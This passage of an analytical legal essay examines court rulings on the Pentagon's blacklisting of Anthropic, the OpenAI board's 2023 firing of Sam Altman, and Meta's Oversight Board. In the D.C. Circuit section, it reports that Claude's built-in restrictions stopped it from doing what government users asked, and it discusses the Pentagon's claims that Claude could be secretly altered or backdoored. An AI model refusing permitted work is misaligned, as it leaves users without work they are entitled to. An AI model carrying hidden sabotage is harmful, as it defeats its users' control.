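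The government replied that it would have judged the risk the same way if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. Lin rejected this for several reasons. Anthropic's two restrictions had been in force for two years, during which the Pentagon cleared the company for classified work and praised its product. Nobody in the record mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute was in the news. The government pointed to an earlier email in which Michael wrote about "trust", but he had been asking Anthropic to trust the Pentagon.

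Lin also relied on a brief in which the government's lawyers had written that the Pentagon feared secret changes to Claude "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". If that was true, she reasoned, Anthropic would have been banned even if it had accepted the contract terms, so its refusal could not explain the ban.

Courts give the government more room to react to speech when it acts as an employer or a customer, and the government asked Lin to apply that more lenient standard. She thought the standard did not apply to a ban on private companies' dealings with one another, and she held that the government would lose under it anyway. At the hearing, she had asked whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the President, and the government's lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no.

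### The memo and the changing explanation

Lin also ruled for Anthropic under the Administrative Procedure Act. She held that the company did not meet section 3252's definition of a risk, because the statute is aimed at covert sabotage and Anthropic had openly refused a contract term. Michael had written that the company's terms triggered the definition because they amounted to "an operational veto." Lin thought that reading could turn any stubborn supplier into an adversary of the United States.

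Relying on the census ruling, Lin also found that the stated reasons appeared pretextual. Michael's memo was the government's entire analysis, and he wrote it after Trump and Hegseth had announced the result. The government cited *Biden v. Texas* for the principle that an official may begin with a preference. Lin answered that the official in that case had taken six weeks to reconsider, whereas Michael's memo appeared one business day after Hegseth's post. The only supporting document from before the announcement was a contractor's due diligence report dated 26 February, two days after the ultimatum. It contained no evidence of the risks the Pentagon later described.

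The explanation then changed during the lawsuit. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that this was impossible, because a deployed Claude model does not change and the company cannot access it, alter it or switch it off. To update the software, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

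In his next declaration, dated 24 March, Michael omitted the claim and wrote only about the danger that Anthropic might corrupt a future version. The government later told Lin that real-time access to Claude was "not DoW's true concern", although Michael had presented it as the main danger in his memo.

A changed explanation is a familiar sign of pretext in employment cases, but it doesn't prove Michael was lying. He may have misunderstood how Claude works and corrected himself when he learned more. An honest mistake would not be pretext, though it would still leave the designation without its main justification.

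His behaviour at the time is harder to reconcile with a sincere fear of sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the designation, he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." A new contract might have removed the danger that Anthropic would openly refuse a mission. It would have offered less protection against backdoors, since a company willing to sabotage its software would presumably also be willing to sign a contract promising not to.

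Lin first found significant evidence of pretext in the administrative record alone. That allowed her to admit the email, which was outside the record, under an exception for cases of bad faith. She wrote that her conclusion did not depend on the email, so an appeals court could discard it without undoing her finding. She used outside evidence more freely on the constitutional claims, which courts do not confine to the administrative record.

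The government also used late evidence, adding Michael's two declarations to the record although he wrote both after the decision. It also relied on a leaked memo in which Amodei told his staff that some of the Pentagon's public messaging was "just straight up lies". The memo looks like an after-the-fact reason, because the news article that revealed it was dated 4 March, the day after Hegseth made his determination. Lin saw no sign that Hegseth had known of the memo when he made it.

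### Boilerplate where Congress asked for reasons

Section 3252 requires the Secretary to send congressional committees a discussion of the less intrusive measures he considered and why they were not reasonably available, not just a statement that nothing milder would work. Hegseth sent six committees identical letters that repeated the statute's wording but named no alternatives, and Lin found none discussed elsewhere in the record.

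An obvious alternative to blacklisting Anthropic was to stop buying Claude, and Amodei had offered to make that easier. The government argued in court that Anthropic could then still have done military work as a subcontractor. Michael had not mentioned that problem in his memo, and Lin pointed out that ordinary contracting rules already restrict the use of excluded companies as subcontractors.

Such boilerplate is useful to a reviewing court in a way that Congress probably did not intend. Hegseth did not explain why an ordinary contract termination would fail, and nobody could later produce the thinking behind his finding, so Lin could infer that he had not considered the question. If he had written a page of reasons, she would have had to decide whether they were good enough.

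The Pentagon also broke its own rules about who should assess the risk. Its regulations give that job to the Under Secretary for Intelligence. Michael, whose post covers research and engineering, said his office had taken over AI assessments after a reorganisation, but nobody had amended the regulations. As a result, the official who declared Anthropic a threat was also trying to get it to sign a contract.

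Lin also held that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process by acting without notice. She thought the company could easily have corrected the misunderstanding about its technology if anyone had asked. Nine days before her ruling, the D.C. Circuit had required advance notice in *Hesai Technology* for a firm that the Pentagon labelled a Chinese military company.

Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled against the company on claims involving agencies that had done nothing or had taken only interim steps. She held that it was otherwise entitled to a declaration that the government had acted unlawfully, an order setting aside the designation and Hegseth's directive, and a permanent injunction. A separate order was to set out the terms. The government wanted her to send the designation back without setting it aside, but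 she thought its defects were too serious for that.

This is a stronger remedy than the census plaintiffs won, because Ross could have tried again with a better explanation. The Pentagon can still choose another AI supplier and end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

### The D.C. Circuit's reading of the same dispute

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to reject Anthropic's challenge to the section 4713 exclusion. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk in the continued use of Claude.

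Katsas first pointed out that Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written constitution, whose principles include respect for privacy and political freedom, and that the company blocks some tasks altogether, such as helping to make biological weapons. He noted that such restrictions had stopped Claude "on more than one occasion" from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform as needed. In this account, the danger comes largely from design choices that Anthropic has stated openly, so the argument doesn't require suspecting the company of hiding a backdoor.

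Lin had described some of the same events and thought them minor. When Claude refused prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. In the military episode, an unnamed Anthropic executive made a comment to a software vendor. The record before Lin did not show what the executive was worried about, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to that military use.

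Katsas accepted that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but he could "discern no causal connection between the two". Eugene Volokh, a law professor who quotes this part of the opinion at length on Reason, summarizes it in his headline as finding that the designation stemmed from refused contract terms and not from speech.

Katsas relied mainly on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon included it in a $200 million award and tried to expand the relationship. The Pentagon did not punish Anthropic after Amodei's essay in January either, and the talks continued. Hegseth acted only after Anthropic's final refusal.

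Katsas gave little weight to Hegseth's insults, writing that such rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether the executive branch acted lawfully. He thought Hegseth's underlying complaint was about a contract. Hegseth had called Anthropic's conduct a "textbook case of how not to do business" with the Pentagon and repeated his demand for unrestricted access for every lawful purpose.

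The due process claim failed because the Pentagon promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and its reasons, then gave the company a fair chance to object. Section 4713 normally requires an agency to give notice before an exclusion, but lets it delay notice for urgent national security reasons. The Pentagon reconsidered its decision and reaffirmed it on 3 June. Anthropic filed a second petition against that decision (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*), and the court decided both petitions together.

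#### How much Katsas deferred

Katsas deferred considerably to the Pentagon. He looked for support for its conclusion and did not require proof that Anthropic was likely to do anything wrong. According to the Clearinghouse, he considered weighing the risks of a new technology part of Hegseth's responsibility. He and Rao had questioned at the May hearing whether the court could second-guess the Secretary at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

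He also considered future versions of Claude. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes him telling Anthropic's lawyer that AI three months later would be "totally different from the AI of today". Evidence that the current model is safe doesn't fully answer that worry. Lin responded that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides whether to deploy it, and that the government had offered no evidence that these tests were inadequate. Testers can miss problems in any AI company's models, and the government had conceded in her court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

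#### Henderson's dissent

According to Volokh, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not need to decide the First Amendment claim. The Clearinghouse instead summarises her as arguing that Anthropic fell within the Act's definition of a supply chain risk. This is almost certainly a mistake, because that view would have left her with no statutory objection on that point. It also conflicts with her remarks in May, when she told the lawyers that she saw no "evidence of maliciousness" and called the Pentagon's action "a spectacular overreach".

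Henderson's dissent overlaps only partly with Lin's ruling. She would have ruled for Anthropic without deciding what motivated Hegseth. A finding that an agency lacked the power to act is often safer on appeal than a finding that it lied, because judges don't have to choose between competing accounts of someone's motives.

### Why the courts disagreed

The statutes' wording explains some of the conflict. A domestic company with a Top Secret clearance is hard to call "an adversary", but it is plainly "any person". "Manipulate" also describes the open design of a model more naturally than "subvert" does. But section 4713 lists manipulation after sabotage and malicious functions, which may suggest that Congress meant something similarly hostile. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when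 Congress's own words pointed to different threats. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, an industry group that supported Anthropic in court, argues that contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a risk.

| | Lin's ruling | The D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Actions under review | Trump's directive, Hegseth's directive and the section 3252 designation | The section 4713 exclusion |
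| Who can pose a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Main risk considered | Secret tampering with Claude | Restrictions that might stop Claude from working as needed |
| Notice | The company should have had it in advance | Prompt notice and a later chance to object were enough |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |

The judges were also reviewing different actions. Trump's order applied to agencies with no role in national security. Hegseth's ban on contractors covered business unrelated to the military, and the government conceded that no statute authorised it. Measures so much broader than the supposed danger are good evidence that the government wanted to punish Anthropic. The exclusion before the D.C. Circuit was narrower and easier to explain as a decision about what the military should buy.

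Neither of those differences explains why the courts disagreed about motive. Both had Michael's memo and Hegseth's post, and both looked for what had changed just before the ban. Katsas concluded that the refusal must have caused the ban, because years of advocacy had gone unpunished. Lin concluded that the publicity must have caused it, since the contractual restrictions had been in place for two years without punishment.

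Neither comparison shows whether Anthropic's refusal or its criticism led to the blacklisting. Before autumn 2025 the Pentagon had not asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions, so its earlier acceptance of them is weak evidence of how it would treat a refusal. In January it still hoped for a deal, which gave it a reason to overlook the essay. Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a final refusal and a public criticism, and Hegseth acted the next day.

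The ultimatum is the best evidence for Katsas's view. Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei's statement, and by the undisputed account of the meeting, his condition was that Anthropic accept the contract term. He did not ask Amodei to stop giving interviews. He had also set the date in advance, so his acting the day after the statement proves less than Lin suggested. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly about employers in *Breeden*.

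The memo is the best evidence for Lin's view. Michael could have based the risk entirely on the term Anthropic refused, but he wrote that the company's conduct in the press had increased it. The government may well not have imposed the ban without the refusal, and the publicity may have made its response harsher. When motives are mixed in this way, the burden of proof matters a great deal. Lin required the government to show that it would have taken the same measures anyway, while Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion. Because Katsas found no connection, the government had nothing to rebut.

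Hegseth may have wanted to force Anthropic to accept his terms, or to show other suppliers what would happen if they refused, a third possible motive that fits neither ruling well. That motive would defeat a First Amendment claim, just as Melvin Hicks lost because his managers' campaign against him might have been personal and not racial, but it would not make the stated reason true. If accepting the term would have prevented the designation, as the ultimatum implied, then Hegseth probably did not act out of fear of secret sabotage. If accepting it would have made no difference, as the government's brief to Lin suggested, then Katsas's explanation is doubtful.

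The government's best defense is to argue that the refusal itself made Anthropic untrustworthy, because a supplier that insists on limits has more reason to build them into its product. Katsas came close to this argument when he said the Pentagon viewed the contractual relationship as creating a security risk. This account of the decision is coherent, but much milder than Michael's warning about a hostile party with backdoors.

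### *Trump v. Hawaii* and the case for deferring to expertise

Courts have long deferred to the executive branch on national security. In the leading recent example, *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld a presidential proclamation restricting entry to the United States from several countries, most of them mainly Muslim. The challengers quoted Trump's own statements about Muslims to argue that the proclamation's real purpose was religious hostility. The Court assumed that it could look beyond the proclamation's text, but it asked only whether the policy was plausibly related to the government's stated security aim, and found that it was.

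A year later, the same Court rejected a contrived reason in the census case. Neither ruling settles what judges should do when an agency gives a national security reason that appears to be false.

Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext*, published after Lin's preliminary injunction, proposes that judges defer when officials make a real operational judgment and apply the census ruling when officials use a security power to punish. A judge would consider whether the action is an operational choice or a legal sanction, whether its consequences fit the risk the statute addresses, and whether the record supports the stated reason. Judges would largely defer to a Pentagon decision that Claude was unsuitable for a weapons system, but they would scrutinize an order telling private companies to avoid Anthropic much more closely.

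The obvious objection comes from *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), in which the Supreme Court warned judges against second-guessing security clearance decisions. Political opponents can always allege bad faith, and a judge who accepts the allegation too easily may end up deciding whom the military should trust. Just Security argues that *Egan* should apply only to decisions about access to secrets and intelligence systems. For sanctions, it says, a judge only has to do the ordinary judicial work of comparing the stated reason with the record.

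The distinction between an operational choice and a sanction works well for Trump's government-wide order and for Hegseth's ban on contractors. It is less decisive for the exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld, which both controls what runs on military systems and costs Anthropic business as a subcontractor. Most exclusions from government contracts similarly serve an operational purpose and cost the excluded company business, so the distinction will often be disputed.

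It may be more useful to ask whether the officials who claim deference used their expertise. The Pentagon's specialists had spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before clearing it for secret work, and the government had approved Claude at the highest security levels for unclassified data. The adverse assessment came from the official negotiating the contract, not from the intelligence office the regulations named, and it depended heavily on a technical claim that the government later stopped defending. On these facts, deferring to Michael's memo meant preferring it to the Pentagon's own vetting.

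Defenders of the ban can fairly answer that those checks were about secrecy and computer security, and were not designed to predict whether a model trained on ethical principles would hesitate in a war. Military officials probably understand the consequences of that hesitation better than judges do. But a judge needs no military knowledge to see that a prediction lacks supporting evidence, or that its author changed it within a week.

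### Where the cases stand

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the Clearinghouse listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In April, the government had appealed against Lin's preliminary injunction, but both sides asked the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California, to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

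## The OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman

No law required OpenAI's board to explain why it removed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, whereas a statute required the Pentagon to put its findings about Anthropic in writing. The directors still said that Altman had not been candid with them, but they would not tell the public what he had not been candid about. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were losing their seats.

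### The board's powers

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. It restructured in 2019 to take money from investors, but the nonprofit's board kept control of the whole organisation. According to OpenAI (2023), most directors were independent, and the independent directors held no equity. Their job was to prioritise OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI as capable as people, "benefits all of humanity".

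Choosing and dismissing the chief executive is one of the main jobs of a nonprofit board. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified in 2026 that a board may discharge a chief executive who isn't advancing the mission. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Elon Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour as an expert witness in a lawsuit against OpenAI, but this part of his testimony was hardly controversial.

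The directors had a legal duty to explain Altman's removal to almost nobody. If someone had sued, the business judgment rule would probably have protected them. The nonprofit had no shareholders who could demand its minutes or vote the directors out, which protected the board from investors who cared more about profit than the mission. But the directors still depended on OpenAI's employees and on Microsoft, which had pledged to invest $13 billion. Although neither had a legal right to an explanation, either could do the company great harm if the board didn't give one.

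### The statement and the next five days

Four of the six directors signed the dismissal on 16 November: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founder; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. The other two directors were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

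The directors announced the next day that, after "a deliberative review process", they had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They said this had hindered the board's work and that they no longer had confidence in him. They gave no example, date or subject. Lopatto (2026) reports Altman's testimony that when the directors told him of their decision, he answered that "this is a terrible way to execute it". They said it was too late to stop.

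Brockman, whom the board had removed as its chairman, quit in protest. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that at one meeting, other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the firing or resign, and said they would quit otherwise. The executives included Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whom the board had just made interim chief executive.

By Sunday Murati was trying to rehire Altman, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. The directors also issued a second statement, now blaming Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency in his interactions with the board", which they said had made it impossible to supervise the company properly. They again gave no examples. Late that night Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team there.

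On Monday hundreds of employees threatened to follow them. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that more than 750 eventually signed a letter complaining about "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman". Murati was the first to sign, and Sutskever signed too. The board agreed on 21 November to take Altman back. D'Angelo stayed on the board, and Bret Taylor joined as chair, along with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary.

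The directors did say more in private. In the early hours of Monday, Murati texted Altman that they had "walked me through all the reasons" why he couldn't be chief executive. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports her later testimony that the board "wasn't transparent with regard to firing Sam". She may have found the reasons inadequate, or thought two days too long to wait for them.

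### What came out later

In December 2023 Toner said that the dismissal was about trust and not AI safety. Fortune (2023) reported that she declined to describe the events behind it.

Taylor and Summers meanwhile hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. It interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. The two directors' committee released only a summary of the findings, through OpenAI, in March 2024. According to this summary, WilmerHale found that the November announcement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales", and that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale also found that the prior board had moved quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. It concluded that the board had acted within its discretion,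 but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

The finding that the announcement was accurate deserves some weight, because it was awkward for a board that had just declared full confidence in Altman. But it concerns the directors' motives, and WilmerHale could believe that they dismissed Altman for a lack of candour without deciding whether he had misled them. The remark about removal is also weaker than it sounds, because a board with broad discretion can dismiss someone without being required to. And a process without a full inquiry doesn't seem to have been the "deliberative review" that the directors had announced.

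Toner gave details in May 2024. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes her accusing Altman of withholding information, misrepresenting events and "in some cases outright lying to the board". She said that the directors learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. OpenAI told Fortune (2024) that it was "disappointed that Miss Toner continues to revisit these issues" and pointed to the WilmerHale review.

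#### Sutskever's memo

Before the vote, the three independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever about the memo under oath in October 2025. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would make the discussions "disappear".

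The memo is the best evidence that the announcement was sincere. Sutskever wrote it before the dismissal, for the people who would decide, and didn't expect the public to read it. He had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year and was waiting until most directors were no longer obviously friendly with him. This is less suspicious than it might look, because Sutskever was collecting evidence for a complaint he already had, whereas Wilbur Ross's staff in the census case searched for a reason they could present to the public.

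The memo is much weaker as evidence about Altman's conduct. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever repeated a claim that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, and he didn't check it. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he hadn't spoken to the people named in the memo, he said it hadn't occurred to him. He had suggested that the directors talk to some of them, but didn't know whether anyone had. He told the lawyer that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

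The directors would have had trouble under the Sixth Circuit's stricter version of the honest-belief defence if they had only the memo to rely on. Toner says they had more, and testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns added to worries the board already had.

#### The trial testimony

Musk, another OpenAI co-founder, sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had abandoned the organization's charitable mission to enrich themselves. At the trial in spring 2026, jurors heard from people on both sides of Altman's dismissal.

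Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Toner described "a pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause". McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns": lies, resistance to oversight, and complaints from senior staff. She also said others at OpenAI had begun to copy Altman's dishonesty.

Murati, the source of much of the memo, confirmed some of it. She testified that Altman had once told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said "no", according to Futurism. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) also quotes her as saying that he told one person one thing and another "completely the opposite". But she had wanted him to stay, and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification.

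Altman denied trying to deceive the board and said he felt bad about "the misunderstandings". When Musk's lawyer raised the directors' charge about his candour, Altman answered, "I do have doubts that was the full reason", according to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026). He added that the directors had asked him to come back the next morning.

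Several witnesses had reasons to slant their accounts. Toner and McCauley were defending a decision that had led to the loss of their board seats. Murati and Sutskever had each since founded a rival company, and Sutskever had kept a financial interest in OpenAI. Shivon Zilis, a former director, agreed that the board had been extremely concerned about the way Altman released ChatGPT. She works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. Still, the witnesses' descriptions of Altman's conduct are similar, even though they didn't all want the same outcome.

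### The verdict

The nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that their verdict was only advisory. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed his claims, DW reported. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality*.

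The case matters here because it produced sworn testimony from people who had previously spoken only on podcasts, through lawyers or not at all. The verdict is not evidence of why the directors fired Altman or whether he lied to them, because the jurors considered only the timing of Musk's claims. Even a decision on the merits would have concerned OpenAI's charitable duties and the money its leaders made.

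### A true reason with too little in it

On this evidence, the stated reason was very probably real. Employers who invent a reason often change it later, but the directors' explanation has stayed much the same from the memo to the trial and has become more detailed.

The board's stated reason was incomplete. The announcement covered only what Altman told the board. The memo was largely about how he treated his executives, and both McCauley and Toner listed the executives' complaints among the reasons for the dismissal. Altman may therefore be right that he never heard the full reason. But an incomplete reason is different from a contrived one. Ross lost because his only stated reason had played no real part in his decision, and nothing suggests that the same was true of the directors.

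Toner's position is harder to assess because she had a personal stake. In October 2023 she had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, and she says Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board. A director who dismisses an executive to keep her own seat is acting for an improper purpose. The board had six directors, so the other three votes against Altman would not have been a majority without hers. But she also says the directors were already seriously discussing his dismissal. Sutskever, who had no such stake, voted with her even though he thought her paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" and had at one point supported her removal.

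The directors' behaviour over the weekend also seems to conflict with their statement. Frederick Schauer argues that people who give a reason commit themselves to acting on it. By that standard, directors who can't trust a chief executive shouldn't want him back a day later. Altman asked Murati about this early on Monday, because the board had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". She replied that the directors wanted a new chief executive in place that night. They may have discussed his return only because the company was collapsing. In that case, the discussions would show how much pressure they were under but little about why they had dismissed him.

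The announcement failed mainly because nobody outside the board could check it. "Not consistently candid" could describe a chief executive who had hidden a dangerous discovery or one who had exaggerated in a budget meeting. People online soon came up with conspiracy theories about the real reason. If the directors had mentioned the release of ChatGPT, employees could at least have asked whether the complaint was true and whether it mattered.

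### Whether the board was really worried about safety

Many people suspected that the directors had fired Altman over the danger of OpenAI's technology and were hiding that reason. Some evidence supports this. Murati texted Altman during the crisis that the directors didn't want his "hand on agi". Sutskever testified that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied that this would be consistent with the mission. He also described a brief discussion that weekend of a merger with Anthropic, a company with a reputation for caution, and said that Toner had seemed the most supportive. Toner disputes his account of the merger discussion.

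The evidence that the dismissal was not about safety is stronger. Toner denied within weeks that it was, WilmerHale reached the same conclusion, and Murati called her concerns "completely management related". In *OpenAI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (TheZvi) concludes that it was mostly a dispute about lying and management. He thinks Altman's side then found it useful to blame people worried about AI safety.

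But some of the alleged dishonesty was about safety procedures, and Toner said it left the board unable to tell how well they were working. Even a director who thought OpenAI's current models were harmless could object strongly to that, because the board would need accurate information once the models became dangerous. McCauley said the directors doubted they could oversee the company just as "the stakes" were about to get much higher. WilmerHale's finding that the dismissal "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety" may therefore be accurate but misleading. The directors thought they couldn't rely on Altman to tell them if a product was unsafe, although they apparently didn't think any product was.

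### Whether fuller reasons would have changed the result

Sutskever had written the memo and Murati had supplied most of its evidence, so they knew the case against Altman better than almost anyone. Both still signed the letter demanding his return, so it seems doubtful that a paragraph of reasons in the announcement would have persuaded 750 of their colleagues.

Their motives for signing support this. Sutskever said he was trying to save the company from destruction. According to Sarkari Forms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, feared that without Altman her colleagues would end up at Microsoft, where she expected even less concern for safety. Someone with either motive could believe every accusation against Altman and still want him back. Microsoft's job offer also made it easy for everyone to leave together.

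Taylor and Summers provide similar evidence, since they had access to the full review and still kept Altman. However, they had joined the board as part of the deal that brought him back. California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk* describes questions from Musk's lawyer suggesting that Altman's conditions had included replacing the old directors. D'Angelo is more interesting because he had voted for the dismissal, yet he was on the board when it unanimously endorsed Altman in March.

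Mowshowitz thinks the dismissal would have succeeded if Sutskever, the other directors and Murati had been open from the start. His argument is reasonable given the timing. On Friday, employees had not yet organised and Microsoft had offered them nothing. By Monday, they were choosing between Altman and the likely collapse of their company. Toner believes Murati could have made the decision legitimate by telling her team that her own complaints had contributed to it. Instead, Toner said, Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind".

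No one can know whether giving specific reasons would have changed the outcome. Specific reasons would probably have kept some employees from signing the letter and given Microsoft's leaders claims they had to answer, but the people who could empty the company also had money and jobs at stake. Good reasons on Friday seem likely, at most, to have given the directors a chance. By Monday, the directors needed the support of people who had already decided that the company's survival mattered more than whether the directors were right.

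### Why the directors kept quiet

According to TechYes' *OpenAI Helen Toner explains why Sam Altman was fired*, Toner said that if Altman had suspected anything, he would have done everything he could to stop the directors from reaching a vote. That explains why they gave him no warning, but not why they said so little after removing him.

By then the directors had to consider their sources. Much of the evidence about Altman's management came from Murati, who was running the company and, according to Toner, was "totally uninterested" in telling her team about her part in the decision. A detailed account might have exposed her. If directors can't protect an executive's confidence, other executives may not confide in them.

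The directors also faced legal risks. Accusing a well-known executive of specific lies risks a defamation suit, and much of the memo was hearsay. Altman wondered in texts to Murati whether the board was preparing "crazy lawsuits" against him. An OpenAI lawyer told Toner that she might breach her fiduciary duties as a director if she didn't resign, because the company could collapse.

These are good reasons for leaving out some details, but not all of them. The directors knew firsthand, not through Murati, that they had learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. Truth is a defence to defamation in the United States, and they could have limited their statement to what they had seen or could document. Toner made most of these accusations on a podcast six months later. The vague announcement had legal risks of its own, since in it the board publicly called Altman dishonest without offering any support.

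### What a duty to give specific reasons would have required

The directors stated a reason, so a duty to state some reason would have changed nothing. A duty to give specific reasons would have required them to name the conduct that made them lose confidence in Altman. Their later accounts suggest what they could have said on 17 November.

| Possible reason | How the directors knew | Main difficulty |
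|---|---|---|
| Altman released ChatGPT without telling the board | Their own experience | It had happened a year earlier |
| He didn't tell them he owned the startup fund | Their own experience | He said he made no money from it |
| He gave them inaccurate information about safety processes | Their own experience, according to Toner | They would have needed dates and documents |
| He lied to directors in order to remove Toner | The directors he spoke to | Toner had a personal stake |
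| He misled Murati about a model's safety review | Murati, through Sutskever | It could identify her, and Sutskever had not checked it |
| He set executives against one another | Mostly Murati and Sutskever | It depended on private conversations |

The first four could have gone into a public statement of perhaps 200 words. For the last two, the directors could have said that senior executives had raised serious concerns about Altman's management, and given the details in confidence to Microsoft and the executive team. If the duty had also covered the real reason, the directors would have had to include those complaints, even though the first four might have looked sufficient on their own.

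Writing such a statement would also have tested the decision. Someone would have had to ask the company's lawyers what they had told Altman about the safety review. Someone would probably have asked why the release of ChatGPT justified a dismissal in November 2023 and not a year earlier. The directors' answer was that they had come to see a pattern, but they would have had to work out which incidents belonged to it and how sure they were of each. Sutskever thought the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. A duty to be specific might have delayed the vote by days, and each extra day would have increased the chance that Altman found out.

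Specific reasons would also have given Altman something to rebut. Toner said that he could always produce an "innocuous-sounding explanation" for a single incident, and he would presumably have offered one for each reason. Employees with no experience of the board would have had to judge whether several small explanations added up to a large problem, much as the Eleventh Circuit now tells judges to weigh scattered evidence of pretext together. Some would have sided with Altman anyway, but they would have been arguing about his conduct rather than about what the directors might be hiding.

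## Published reasons for content decisions at Meta's Oversight Board and in the European Union

Social media companies make millions of decisions a day to remove or restrict posts. Meta created and funds the Oversight Board, which picks a small number of disputed posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads and publishes a long decision on each. The European Union requires platforms to send every affected user a short statement of reasons and file a copy in a public database, which now holds billions of statements.

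### How the Oversight Board works

The board began work in 2020, with academics, media veterans and civil society figures as members, according to Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*. Its authority comes from a charter (Oversight Board, 2023), which lets it demand information from Meta, interpret Meta's content rules and order the company to allow or remove a post. No statute requires the board to explain its decisions, but the charter calls for "prompt, written explanations" of them.

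Wccftech's *Facebook Reveals Details About Content Oversight Board* reports that under the original charter, a panel of five hears each case, with at least one member from the region concerned. The panel circulates its decision to the whole board, which can send the case to a new panel if a majority disagrees. The board doesn't reveal who sat on a panel, so readers can compare the board's reasons across cases but not those of any one member. Since 2023 the board has also issued expedited decisions, which take days, and summary decisions, in which Meta has already reversed itself after hearing from the board (Oversight Board's *How we do our work* gives the dates).

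Meta funds the board through a trust, to which it committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. The bylaws the board adopted in June 2025 cover how members are appointed and removed and how the budget is approved (Oversight Board, 2025). The trust makes it harder for Meta to punish the board for an unwelcome ruling, but the board will eventually need more of Meta's money.

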